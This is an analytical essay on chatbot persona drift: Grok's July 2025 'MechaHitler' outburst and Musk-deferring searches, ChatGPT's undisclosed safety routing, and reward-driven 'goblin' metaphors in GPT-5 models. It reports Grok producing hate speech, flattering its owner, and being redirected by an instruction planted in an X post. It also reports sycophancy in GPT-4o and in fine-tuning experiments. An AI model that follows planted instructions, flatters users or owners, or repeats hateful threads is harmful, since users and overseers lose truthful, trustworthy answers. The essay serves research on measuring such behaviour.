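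The July outbursts came on Tuesday 8 July. Grok singled out the surname of an account called Steinberg with the words "every damn time". When users asked about this, it explained that the name was Jewish. Asked which historical figure could best deal with the "problem", it named Adolf Hitler. It also called itself MechaHitler, after a character in the video game Wolfenstein 3D, and wrote violent sexual fantasies about real people. That afternoon it stopped posting text. Turkey blocked some access to Grok, and Poland planned to report xAI to the European Commission.

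Neo-Nazi accounts goaded Grok into some of these posts. Mowshowitz warned that messages to Grok can contain invisible instructions, so a screenshot may not show all of its input. He also thought it a slight stretch to say that Grok had proclaimed itself MechaHitler, since a user seems to have pressed it to choose between offensive names. But some replies contained Nazi references that nobody had asked for, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

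xAI's explanation changed over the next four days. On 8 July the company wrote that it had acted to block hate speech before Grok posts, and that reports from users helped it to "update the model where training could be improved". On 9 July Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to please.

xAI published its full account on 12 July, with an apology. It said an update to the code that feeds the @grok bot had mistakenly reactivated old instructions at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. The update was live for 16 hours, so until about 3 p.m. on 8 July. Staff then ran ablations, tests that remove parts of a system to see which one causes a problem. They blamed lines that described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" and told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, reply like a human and keep things engaging.

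In the proposed mechanism, the bot reads a thread before it replies. If the thread is hateful and the instructions favour matching its tone, a hateful reply becomes more likely. Once posted, that reply becomes part of the thread, so the bot reads an even more hateful thread before it replies again.

### Doubts about the July explanation

Nobody outside xAI could check its account against the published prompts, because they did not include the lines that xAI blamed. Willison found that the sentence about offending politically correct people appeared nowhere in the history of the GitHub repository. The instruction may have been older than the repository, which began only in May. But in that case the live system could still load instructions that xAI had not published, and a researcher who copied the GitHub prompt would not have reproduced the public bot.

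xAI's account also starts too late, on the night of 7 July, to cover the changes users noticed after the weekend update. Mowshowitz quotes a user who saw the answer about Democrats and pointed out that the published prompts had not changed, so she suspected a change in how Grok selected its sources. Walls, who had exposed the February instruction, noticed that xAI had also removed lines advising caution about X posts and search results. Either change could have made Grok more willing to repeat what it found on X before the old instructions came back.

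Other critics denied that the outburst was an accident. Techdirt's *Grok Becomes ‘MechaHitler,’ Twitter Becomes X* traced it to lines that xAI had deliberately added to the public prompt. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* called the apology "a flimsy excuse" and blamed Musk's efforts to build his politics into the chatbot. The old and new instructions both encourage Grok to disregard political correctness. A software error could have reactivated the old one while the company was deliberately pushing in the same direction.

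xAI's handling of the published line about politically incorrect claims gives its account some support. The company removed the line on 8 July, but the prompts it released after the apology contained a similar one, with an added demand for empirical evidence. If xAI had found this line to be the main cause, it would have had a strong reason to leave it out. But Musk may have wanted to keep the policy whatever the tests found.

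The blogger Sean Goedecke compared the episode with the sycophantic GPT-4o and called both failures "of degree, not of kind". OpenAI wanted a pleasant chatbot, Musk wanted a more right-wing one, and both got more than they intended. This seems a fair reading of Grok's shift to the right after the weekend. It fits the praise of Hitler less well, because the praise damaged the product and xAI stopped it the same day.

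### Whether the fault was independent of the model

xAI wrote that the faulty update was "independent of the underlying language model that powers @grok", in a post quoted by afaqs' *Elon Musk's Grok AI apologises for its horrific behaviour* (2025). This can mean that xAI had not changed the model that night, but it can also suggest the much stronger claim that the model played no part in the result.

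There is reasonable evidence for the weaker claim. The worst behaviour began and ended within a day, which fits a change of instructions better than retraining. Mowshowitz also found no reports of similar answers from the private version of Grok. If both versions ran on the same model, the cause must have been something outside the model, such as its instructions or the threads it was reading. However, this comparison is informal. Far more people were trying to provoke the public bot, and fewer people see the answers given in private chats.

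Ian Bicking, a programmer quoted by Willison, had objected to the stronger claim even before xAI made it. He argued that a small edit to a system prompt cannot push other companies' models into Nazism, and that even if an edit had caused Grok's behavior, this would suggest that xAI took a looser approach to safety. Mowshowitz was likewise confident that the published line would not have had that effect on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

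Solomon Messing, a New York University researcher who once worked at Twitter, thought a change in training was a more likely cause than a system prompt. In Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* he said that he would normally prevent hateful answers through post-training or a separate detector, and that relying on one line of the prompt would be like attaching an aeroplane's wings with duct tape.

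Another suggested explanation was emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow area, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in many others. On this view, an attempt to train Grok towards Musk's politics could have had much wider effects than anyone planned. Mowshowitz thought some kind of training had probably contributed. The evidence was weak and consisted mainly of Musk's hints that xAI was adjusting the model.

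All these critics wrote before 12 July and had in mind the fairly mild line in the published prompt. An instruction to copy the tone of a thread is much more dangerous when the thread is full of neo-Nazis. This makes a prompt-driven outburst more plausible than the critics had reason to think, but it does not answer Bicking's objection, because the model still had to follow the instruction that far.

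xAI's ablations could not settle the matter either. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model gives 1 hateful reply in 10,000 hostile threads under its normal prompt and 500 with the extra lines. A second model goes from 1 to 5. Deleting the lines cures both, so a company that tested only the first model would conclude that the lines were the cause. Yet the same lines produced 499 extra hateful replies in one model and 4 in the other. The prompt is identical in both cases, so the gap of 495 must come from the models.

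The decisive test would have been to give the three lines xAI blamed, with the same threads, to Grok 3 and several rival models. xAI did not mention such a test in its statement, and researchers can no longer run it because Grok 3 is unavailable. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), which compared Grok 3 with the later Grok 4.3, notes that Grok 3 can no longer be queried.

The same study offers some indirect evidence. Simulated users revealed their political identity while discussing abortion with each chatbot, which was then asked about gun control. Only Grok's answers on guns followed the identity the user had shown on abortion. The version tested was Grok 4.3 in July 2026, a year and several versions after the 2025 outburst, so the result cannot explain that outburst. But it suggests that unusual sensitivity to the user may be a lasting feature of Grok, and this sensitivity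 is close to what Musk meant by "too compliant".

Something outside the model probably triggered the posts of 8 July, and Grok was probably susceptible to it. The posts are good evidence of how well Grok's training protected it against bad instructions and hostile users, but poor evidence that it had stable Nazi opinions, which should also have shown up in private chats. To measure that protection, researchers have to vary the instructions deliberately, because a test under one prompt cannot reveal it.

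### Re-running Grok under its old prompts

In September 2025, the New York Times published *How Elon Musk is Remaking Grok in His Image*, an analysis of Grok's politics. It drew on thousands of answers, according to New England Public Media (2025). The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes the method. Reporters used the API to ask Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago. They repeated the questions under system prompts that xAI had used on different dates, in effect recreating earlier versions of the public bot.

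| Version in 2025 | State of the instructions | An answer in the Times tests |
|---|---|---|
| 16 May | Prompt from just after the South Africa episode | Would not say whether left or right had been more violent since 2016 "without neutral statistics" |
| 6 July | xAI has told Grok to make "politically incorrect" claims | Associated the left with more violent incidents |
| 8 July | xAI has removed that line | Called the number of genders "potentially infinite" |
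| 11 July | xAI has told Grok not to trust mainstream media blindly | Called that idea "subjective fluff" and counted two |

The overall movement was less uniform than these examples suggest. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) quotes the newspaper as reporting that by 11 July the answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, particularly on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination.

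A single political score would hide much of this. If 21 answers moved one point to the right and 14 moved one point to the left, the average over 41 questions would shift by only 7/41, or about 0.17 points, even though 35 answers had changed. Researchers who looked only at the average could conclude that the persona had barely changed.

The political slant of Grok's answers also reversed within days. The first update after the MechaHitler posts moved the answers sharply to the left, and a later one undid this, according to heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"*. On 15 July xAI brought back an earlier prompt that allowed politically incorrect claims. Anyone who collected Grok's replies on X that month, as several research teams did, was sampling replies written under at least four sets of instructions.

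The reporters also tested a version sold to businesses, which they called Unprompted Grok because it runs without these editorial instructions. Its answers to the same questions were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini. This difference is the strongest public evidence that much of the slant came from the prompts, at least on ordinary survey questions. A researcher who used the API without a system prompt would therefore have measured a political persona that most people on X never encountered.

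Such re-runs isolate the effect of the prompt only if every run uses the same model. They also leave out the surrounding thread and whatever the bot retrieved from X. Most importantly, they depend on the published prompt text, so they could not have included the old instructions that xAI blamed for 8 July. The Times results therefore explain Grok's drift over the summer better than its behavior on 8 July, its worst day.

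Kröger and Barkett ran a smaller experiment on Grok 4. They took the long prompt that xAI had published, wrote a second version that gave Grok a conservative Christian outlook, and used a statistical test to compare answers to open-ended questions. The test flagged all 37 comparisons in which the prompts differed and none of the 13 in which they were the same. It worked almost as well on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 with shorter prompts, so Grok is not unusual in responding to its instructions. The test detects any consistent difference in the answers, however small, so it cannot show whether Grok's opinions move further than those of other models.

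### Grok 4's searches for its own identity

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, the day after the outburst. It is a reasoning model, meaning that it works through intermediate steps before it answers, and it can search the web and X during those steps. Users quickly found that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own.

Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced the behaviour on his first attempt. He asked Grok whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine and demanded a one-word answer. In its visible reasoning summary, Grok noted that it had no personal opinions, then searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and answered "Israel". The data scientist Jeremy Howard asked Grok for its opinion on the same conflict and counted 64 citations in the reply, 54 of them about Musk, according to *Grok searches for Elon Musk’s opinion before answering tough questions*.

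To check whether a hidden instruction told Grok to consult Musk's views, Willison asked it for its system prompt and the instructions to its search tool. Neither mentioned Musk. Willison guessed that the model had turned to Musk by connecting three facts: it was Grok, xAI had built it, and Musk owned xAI. Grok's report of its prompt may have been incomplete, but xAI later gave much the same explanation.

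When Willison changed the question from whom "you" support to whom "one" should support, Grok ran general searches and produced a long comparison of both sides. Another user who asked the original question saw Grok search for its own earlier statements instead of Musk's, and it answered "Palestine". The two opposing one-word answers may reflect only which search the model happened to run.

Grok 4 made a similar mistake when asked for its surname. It has none, so it searched the internet for one. By then there were many posts online about the events of 8 July, and the search returned a viral meme in which Grok called itself MechaHitler. Grok 4 then gave that as its name. The public bot's output had changed how its successor described itself, without any retraining.

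Grok had been exposed to such material before. In February, Willison described how someone had posted instructions on X next to an invented keyword, FriedGangliaPartyTrap. Whenever a user mentioned the keyword, Grok 3 found the post and it replied with a haiku praising an AI product. That required a deliberately planted post, whereas in July ordinary jokes and news about Grok were enough.

On 15 July xAI acknowledged both faults and changed the prompts. It added a line, reproduced by Willison (2025), requiring answers to come from Grok's independent analysis, "not from any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". It also instructed Grok that "third-party sources on the web and X cannot be trusted" for questions about its identity, behaviour or preferences, and that it should answer these from its own knowledge and values and avoid searching. xAI later added "even when asked", presumably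 because users could still get Grok to search by asking it to.

These patches changed the system prompt. According to The Decoder, xAI also intended to change the model itself so that it would stop consulting Musk's views. A researcher who used Grok 4 through the API with a different system prompt would not have received the new lines, and might still have seen the old behaviour if search was available.

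The episode raises a serious problem for research that asks a chatbot about itself. When web search is on, the chatbot's answers to a personality questionnaire may summarise what other people have written about it, so they may change with the news even if nothing else changes.

Repeating the test might not expose the error. If the same meme came first in every search, Grok would give the same surname each time, and that consistency would look like a stable self-concept. Comparing answers to questions worded with "you" and with "one" could also mislead researchers. They might take any difference for a gap between Grok's own values and its general judgements, when the wording had only changed what Grok searched for.

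From 15 July, the fix instructed Grok to present "the identity you already know", so any steadier self-description after that date might reflect the instruction rather than a more stable model. To tell which, a researcher would have to ask the same questions with search on and off, and with and without the identity instruction.

Grok continued to defer to its owner after the fix. Later in 2025, users shared answers in which it rated Musk above Albert Einstein for intelligence. Gizmodo's *Grok says Elon Musk is smarter than Einstein* describes a comparison in which a user attributed the same theory about the fall of the Roman Empire first to Musk and then to Bill Gates. Grok agreed with the theory when it was attributed to Musk and rejected it when it was attributed to Gates. One user's screenshots cannot show how common this was. But neither the question about intelligence nor the one about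 Rome asked Grok about itself, so it is unclear whether the July instruction on identity would have applied.

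## ChatGPT's switching between models in September 2025

xAI's edits to Grok's instructions changed the public bot for everyone at once. In late September 2025, ChatGPT's persona began to change in the middle of individual conversations. Users who had chosen GPT-4o, which OpenAI had restored for paying subscribers the month before, found that another model was answering some of their messages. Whether it did so depended on what they had written, and the model menu went on showing GPT-4o.

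### How users identified the other model

Some people noticed the change in tone first. In *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user said replies became more polished and less spontaneous during creative or emotional conversations. Those replies had a GPT-5 label, although the menu still showed GPT-4o.

Such labels already existed. In August, The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes* reported that users could see which model wrote an answer by hovering over the Regenerate button. Sam Altman had promised on 8 August to make this information more transparent, in a post that Willison (2025) reproduced. Users could therefore discover the switch, but only by checking replies one at a time.

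The name gpt-5-chat-safety came from telemetry, the technical data that accompanies each reply and that users don't normally see. A user published the finding on X on 27 September. The next day, *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (Lex, 2025) examined 48 exchanges with ChatGPT. For the switched messages, the telemetry showed that an automatic switcher was on and had sent them to gpt-5-chat-safety.

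Lex also compared two similar requests. "Distil that last reply for me" went to the ordinary GPT-5 model, while "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me", which used Lex's name for the chatbot, went to gpt-5-chat-safety. Lex concluded that the router reacted to personal and emotional language even when nobody was in distress.

The telemetry is strong evidence that the switching happened, because the name gpt-5-chat-safety appears in it and OpenAI confirmed the routing within a day. The telemetry doesn't show whether this was a separately trained model or GPT-5 with different instructions.

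Lex's evidence about the trigger is weaker. The second request added both praise and a name, so the switch could have been caused by either one or by something earlier in the conversation. Lex also classified only the messages that the router had switched. Without knowing how many affectionate messages stayed with the chosen model, Lex can't support the claim that any emotional message triggers a switch. A better test would send each wording many times in new chats, adding the praise and the name separately.

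Lex tested GPT-5's automatic mode, not GPT-4o, and used another AI model to parse the data. The evidence that the router also affected GPT-4o comes from users' reports and from OpenAI, which acknowledged "strong reactions to 4o responses" when it explained the system. The Decoder reported that ChatGPT also appeared to route possible requests for something illegal to a different model, named gpt-5-a-t-mini.

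### What OpenAI had disclosed

OpenAI had announced the plan before users found the router. On 2 September, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) stated that the company would "soon" send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model such as GPT-5-thinking, whichever model the user had selected.

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, gave more detail on 28 September in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. He wrote that OpenAI had started testing the system, which could send a message to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed to take extra care when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics". He said that switching was temporary and happened message by message, and that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked. *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system, parental controls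 on ChatGPT* (Bellan, 2025) reported that the testing had begun that weekend and that OpenAI wanted to learn from it before a wider rollout.

Lex accused OpenAI of justifying a broad system with a narrow policy. The accusation is only partly fair, because the September post had mentioned acute distress only as an example of a sensitive conversation. Still, few readers of that post would have expected complimenting the chatbot to count as one.

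OpenAI had therefore disclosed the most controversial part, that it would override the user's choice of model. The launch was still a silent update, because OpenAI had not disclosed when the switching would start or that a special version of GPT-5 might answer, and it left the threshold for switching vague. heise online's *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics* pointed out that even after Turley's statement it was unclear how sensitive a topic had to be to trigger a switch.

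OpenAI documented the next change better. In a release note of 3 October, it announced an update to GPT-5 Instant, the fast version of GPT-5, and reported that the model now handled distress as well as GPT-5 Thinking did. ChatGPT would send sensitive messages to GPT-5 Instant if the user had selected GPT-5 Auto or a non-reasoning model such as GPT-4o. The note again gave acute distress as its example and did not mention Turley's broader "emotional topics". The model that answered a distressed GPT-4o user could therefore have changed again within about a week, even though the user's selection stayed the same.

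### The safety reason and the users' objection

OpenAI was under pressure to act because it faced a wrongful-death lawsuit over a teenage boy who had died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and because GPT-4o was known to be sycophantic. OpenAI said its tests showed that reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate. In August, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* had reported that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer poor responses than GPT-4o in mental-health emergencies.

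OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published on 27 October, provided stronger evidence. Psychiatrists and psychologists compared answers from GPT-4o and the updated GPT-5 in difficult conversations. The updated GPT-5 gave 39% fewer undesired answers about psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms, 42% fewer where users showed emotional reliance on the chatbot, and 52% fewer about self-harm and suicide. The experts agreed with one another 71–77% of the time, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the differences are large. These results support routing real crises to the October model, but they don't show how well gpt-5-chat-safety performed in September or whether the switch helped people who were not in crisis.

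Bellan reported that many users and experts welcomed the system, but others thought OpenAI was treating adults like children. Paying subscribers had chosen a model for its manner and could not turn the routing off. Nield's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching* quotes one who complained of "silent overrides" and called the model picker "basically UI theater". In the forum thread *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*, a subscriber wrote that a chat had stayed on the restricted model whatever the subject, although Turley had described the switches as temporary. Support staff had attributed the switching to a safety routing test, but the subscriber suspected a bug.

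Even a good detector would cause many unnecessary switches, because crises are rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, which is 500 in a million. Suppose a detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of all other messages (both figures are invented for illustration). Per million messages, it would flag 450 real cases and 9,995 others, so about 96% of the switches would be false alarms. OpenAI made a similar point about its own measurements, where it accepts some false positives to find more of the dangerous conversations.

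A company can reasonably accept many false alarms if a needlessly cautious answer does much less harm than a missed crisis. There is also a case against letting users turn the router off, since some of those most at risk might do so. But neither argument justifies making the switch easy to miss. OpenAI could have kept the protection and put a visible notice on every switched reply.

### When the question selects the model

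After an ordinary update, the new version answers every message, so a researcher who knows the date can separate earlier data from later data. A router can send consecutive messages in the same conversation to two different models, so a date is not enough to separate their answers. When GPT-4o resumes, its input also includes the other model's reply, and it may continue in a similar tone.

The larger problem for research is that the content of a question can determine which model answers it. Suppose a researcher selects GPT-4o in ChatGPT, asks ten neutral and ten distressing questions, and rates the warmth of each answer from 0 to 10. Suppose also that the router sends eight of the distressing questions to another model, and that GPT-4o would score 8 on every question while the other model would score 5.

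| | Average warmth, neutral questions | Average warmth, distressing questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o answers everything | 8 | 8 |
| The other model answers everything | 5 | 5 |
| What the researcher records as GPT-4o | 8 | 5.6 |

Neither model becomes colder when people are upset. The 2.4-point gap comes entirely from the switch, but the researcher would conclude that GPT-4o becomes colder.

The usual precautions would not expose the error. A larger sample, or a repeat of the study under the same router, would only make the false result look more certain. Randomizing the order of the questions would not help either, because the router sends the distressing ones to the other model wherever they come in the order. Randomizing would help if the model were updated halfway through the study, because each version would then answer a similar mix of questions.

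In the example, discarding the switched answers would leave only two distressing questions, probably the mildest ones. OpenAI described the router as part of ChatGPT, so the researcher could instead put all twenty questions to a dated snapshot through the API. That would keep the model constant, but no public snapshot matches the GPT-4o that people were using in ChatGPT.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) compared GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini in 14 emotionally difficult scenarios. The researchers ran each model through every scenario five times and scored the resulting 2,100 replies on six dimensions of psychological safety. They found that the models differed in how they balanced caution and engagement, including how early they detected a crisis, but not in empathy. Although the study did not cover gpt-5-chat-safety, its results suggest that a hidden switch could change the behavior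 that a study of chatbots and distress is meant to measure.

Questions about the chatbot itself may also have triggered switches. One of Lex's switched messages was a question about how the views of "the language model" differed from those of Nexus. A single message is weak evidence, but researchers who study self-reports ask many similar questions. If these often triggered a switch, a researcher could have asked GPT-4o about its identity and received another model's self-description. The router was still live in October 2025, when researchers audited ChatGPT, so the problem lasted beyond the first weekend.

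### Labels and controls in 2026

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, but users still can't be sure that the model they select will answer every message. In mid-2026 they could turn off automatic switching between the fast and reasoning versions of GPT-5.5, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*. This setting controlled switching based on a task's difficulty, and OpenAI did not present it as a way to avoid safety routing. TechRadar's *ChatGPT might not be using the model you think* reported that each option in a simplified menu (Instant, Thinking and Pro) could stand for several models.

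As of late October 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* states that selecting GPT-5.6 Sol keeps a conversation on GPT-5.6, although ChatGPT may still switch models when a user reaches a usage limit. The page does not mention routing by emotional content, so users can't tell from it whether the 2025 system still operates or whether their selection would override it.

ChatGPT can now also carry safety information from one conversation to another through "safety summaries", which OpenAI describes as short notes about earlier signs of serious risk. A model trained for safety reasoning writes them, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time. A distressing question in one chat could therefore make ChatGPT more cautious in another, even without a change of model.

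The labels can contradict each other. In spring 2026, a user reported in LyraHalewick's forum thread *GPT-5.5 thinking silently routed to 5.4 for 8 days* that they had selected GPT-5.5 Thinking but received answers labelled GPT-5.4 Thinking for days. The user's data export listed the default model and the model used for each message, and the latter matched the label. Another user found that the same message was labelled GPT-5.4 on the web and GPT-5.5 in the phone app. When this person asked the chatbot which model it was, it named the selected model in at least 20 tests.

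Either the web label or the chatbot's own answer must have been wrong. The data export suggests the label was right, although it came from a different account. Asking ChatGPT, as Turley advised, is therefore a poor check, since a model may repeat a name from its instructions. The fault eventually disappeared for both users, but nobody from OpenAI explained it in the thread.

The label on a reply may not be reliable either. In August 2026, a user in *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded* (2026) reported that a reply was labelled GPT-5.6 Sol but its metadata listed a smaller GPT-5.5 model. OpenAI staff replied that the company may temporarily limit access to some models because of account activity, and declined to give details of the checks. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting model feature access* lists suspicious logins and possible breaches of the terms of service among the reasons for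 such limits, and states that users "may" receive a notification.

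## The spread of goblin metaphors through GPT-5 models

Starting with GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often, usually as metaphors. Even a label on every reply correctly naming the model version would not have warned ChatGPT users of this change, because it built up over several openly named versions. On 29 April 2026, OpenAI published *Where the goblins came from*, which traced the habit to the training of an optional personality that few people used.

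### How the goblins came to notice

In November, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to check GPT-5.1 for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included. Since the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. A word can become 2.75 times as common and still be rare, and OpenAI did not find the level especially alarming.

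The increase was larger after GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that some users complained the word appeared in "almost every conversation". OpenAI investigated again and this time found a link between the habit and the optional personality, but it did not explain the habit publicly until after it had released GPT-5.5, which had the same habit.

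The public clue was a line in the instructions for Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, which the company publishes on GitHub. Readers found it within about a week of GPT-5.5's release. It began "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" and made an exception only for clearly relevant creatures. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reported that the line appeared twice. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) quotes a 28 April post by Ethan Mollick, who reasoned that OpenAI usually keeps this prompt minimal, so the model would probably mention goblins a lot without the line.

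Barron Roth, a Google employee, posted chat logs in which an agent running on GPT-5.5 used "goblin" several times in one day, apparently to mean "thingy". Nik Pash, who works on Codex at OpenAI, replied that this was "indeed one of the reasons" for the instruction. One person's logs can't show how common the habit was, but Pash's reply confirmed that the instruction was meant to correct the model.

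### From an optional personality to the default one

Until March 2026, "Nerdy" was one of the styles users could choose for ChatGPT's answers. Its system prompt described the model as a playful, wise mentor and instructed it to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. The remaining third of the mentions came from conversations without the Nerdy setting, so the Nerdy prompt could not explain all of them.

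OpenAI had also trained its models to adopt the Nerdy personality, using a reward signal meant to favour that style. Staff used Codex to compare answers the model had written during reinforcement learning, with and without "goblin" or "gremlin", to the same tasks. In 76.2% of the datasets they examined, the Nerdy reward gave higher scores to the answers with those words. This reward came from the company's own attempt to teach a style, unlike the one added before the April 2025 update, which relied on users' ratings.

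The comparison doesn't show that the signal rewarded the word itself. An answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways, and the signal may have rewarded the general tone. OpenAI could check by replacing "goblin" with an ordinary word and scoring the answer again. Either way the habit would grow, because training would reinforce any odd words in the high-scoring answers.

OpenAI describes what followed as a feedback loop. Playful answers with goblins scored well, so the model wrote more of them as training went on. Some of the model's answers then became examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns by imitating sample responses. A model that imitates examples full of goblins will produce goblins even without the Nerdy reward. When staff searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, they found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". They also found too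 many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

### Comparing answers with and without the Nerdy prompt

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. To find out whether the habit was spreading beyond that prompt, OpenAI tracked how often creature words appeared during training in samples with and without it. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both.

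Two rates can rise by the same proportion but by very different amounts. Suppose, using invented numbers, that at the start of training 200 of every 10,000 Nerdy answers mention a goblin, compared with 2 of every 10,000 ordinary answers. If the same training then triples both rates, goblins appear in 400 more Nerdy answers per 10,000 but only 4 more ordinary ones. Few users would notice the change in ordinary answers.

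The comparison shows that the growth did not depend on the Nerdy prompt being in the model's input. It is weaker evidence that the Nerdy reward caused the growth in ordinary answers, because another reward or a batch of training examples could have raised both rates. OpenAI does not report retraining the model without the Nerdy reward while keeping everything else the same, which would test this directly. Its explanation is still the most likely, since the reward did favour creature words, but nobody outside the company has been able to examine the training data.

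Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) reproduced this kind of spread in small open models in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. They fine-tuned each model under a single system prompt, on answers that all mentioned a goblin, and then counted goblins under other prompts. When the training prompt was the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the model's rate of goblin mentions was 61.9 percentage points higher under that prompt than under others. The habit spread much further when the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant". Across 120 fine-tuned models, habits tended to spread more widely when the training prompt put the model in an internal state close to its default one.

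The result for the nerdy prompt seems to count against OpenAI's explanation, because the habit appeared mostly under the prompt used in training. But the outcome changed when the model had already learned the habit under its default prompt. The table shows how often each behaviour appeared in the model's answers. For sycophancy, the researchers trained the model to praise users who had solved a maths problem correctly, then measured how often it endorsed wrong solutions.

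| Fine-tuning | Goblins, special prompt | Goblins, other prompts | Sycophancy, special prompt | Sycophancy, other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% | 60.5% | 52.3% |
| Special prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% | 67.1% | 46.1% |
| Default prompt, then special prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% | 77.5% | 70.8% |

Once the default persona had the goblin habit, further training under a special prompt also strengthened it under the other prompts, from 46.4% to 68.0%. OpenAI's loop could have worked similarly if fine-tuning data had carried goblins into the default persona before a later round of Nerdy training. The experiment makes the loop plausible but does not show how strong it was in the GPT-5 models, because Zhao and colleagues trained their goblin models by imitation, with a goblin in every example.

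### The repairs

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and creature mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped as a result. This could have happened without any change to the model. Based on the figures above, total mentions would fall by about 66% if former Nerdy users began to see goblins at the same rate as other users. A count across all of ChatGPT therefore depends on both the model and the settings people choose.

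The company also removed the reward signal that favoured goblins, and it filtered creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause. OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality with GPT-5.5, yet the model mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had. Employees noticed this as soon as they tested the model in Codex, and OpenAI added the instruction that readers later found on GitHub.

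That instruction covers only Codex. Roth's agent, which ran GPT-5.5 through OpenClaw instead, still used goblin metaphors. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who want the metaphors back. A researcher could therefore measure two different rates of goblin metaphors for the same model in the same product.

Zhao and colleagues tried to prevent the spread by adding a penalty during training whenever the model's answers under its default prompt moved away from those of the original model. In Qwen3-4B, one of their two models, the penalty cut goblin mentions under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5%, while mentions under the training prompt stayed at about 60%. The method doesn't require knowing in advance which habit will spread, but the original model has to be free of that habit, because the penalty preserves whatever the original model already does.

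### No clean starting point

Nobody at OpenAI decided that its models should talk about goblins, so there was no planned change to describe in the release notes. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 had public names and release dates, but these did not help anyone separate affected data from unaffected data. With Grok's prompt edits, researchers could at least try to exclude particular hours or days.

OpenAI acknowledges that the pattern may have started before GPT-5.1, so that model is not a safe cutoff either. Gizmodo reported in April 2026 that some users had been noticing goblins for at least a year. An earlier start is plausible because reinforcement learning can only reward an expression that the model already produces occasionally. The earliest goblin metaphors may have been ordinary ones that the Nerdy reward later made more frequent.

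Gradual drift makes comparisons between neighbouring versions misleading. If a habit becomes 2.75 times as common in one version and then doubles in the next, a researcher who uses the first of these versions as the baseline will report a doubling, even though the habit is now 5.5 times as common as it was originally. Using a dated snapshot does not solve this, because the snapshot includes all the changes that had accumulated by its date.

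If a study finds the same trait in GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the three results may not be independent, because the later versions may have acquired the trait by training on answers written by earlier ones. Testing models from other companies would help, as long as those models had not been trained on OpenAI's outputs.

### Why a drift in values would be harder to see

"Goblin" is a rare word that a simple text search can count exactly, so the search will find a rise from 100 to 275 mentions in a million answers. An attitude has no fixed wording, so researchers usually need people or another model to judge each answer, and judges make mistakes. If a judge recognises 90% of the answers that express some unwanted attitude and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, the same rise in answers expressing that attitude would increase the number flagged from about 50,085 to 50,234. Chance alone would typically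 move each total by more than that difference.

Most people would agree that a coding tool should rarely mention goblins, but they disagree about how often a chatbot should defer to its user or say it has feelings. A company may also adjust these behaviors on purpose, so outsiders could mistake an accident for a policy. And users have less reason to complain about a chatbot that has come to share their opinions than about one that keeps mentioning gremlins.

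In the small-model experiments, sycophancy appeared outside its training prompt more often than the goblin habit did. After training only under a special prompt, the models endorsed wrong solutions in 46.1% of cases under other prompts but mentioned goblins in only 0.4%. Some of that sycophancy may have been there before the training, so the gap may overstate how much more it spread.

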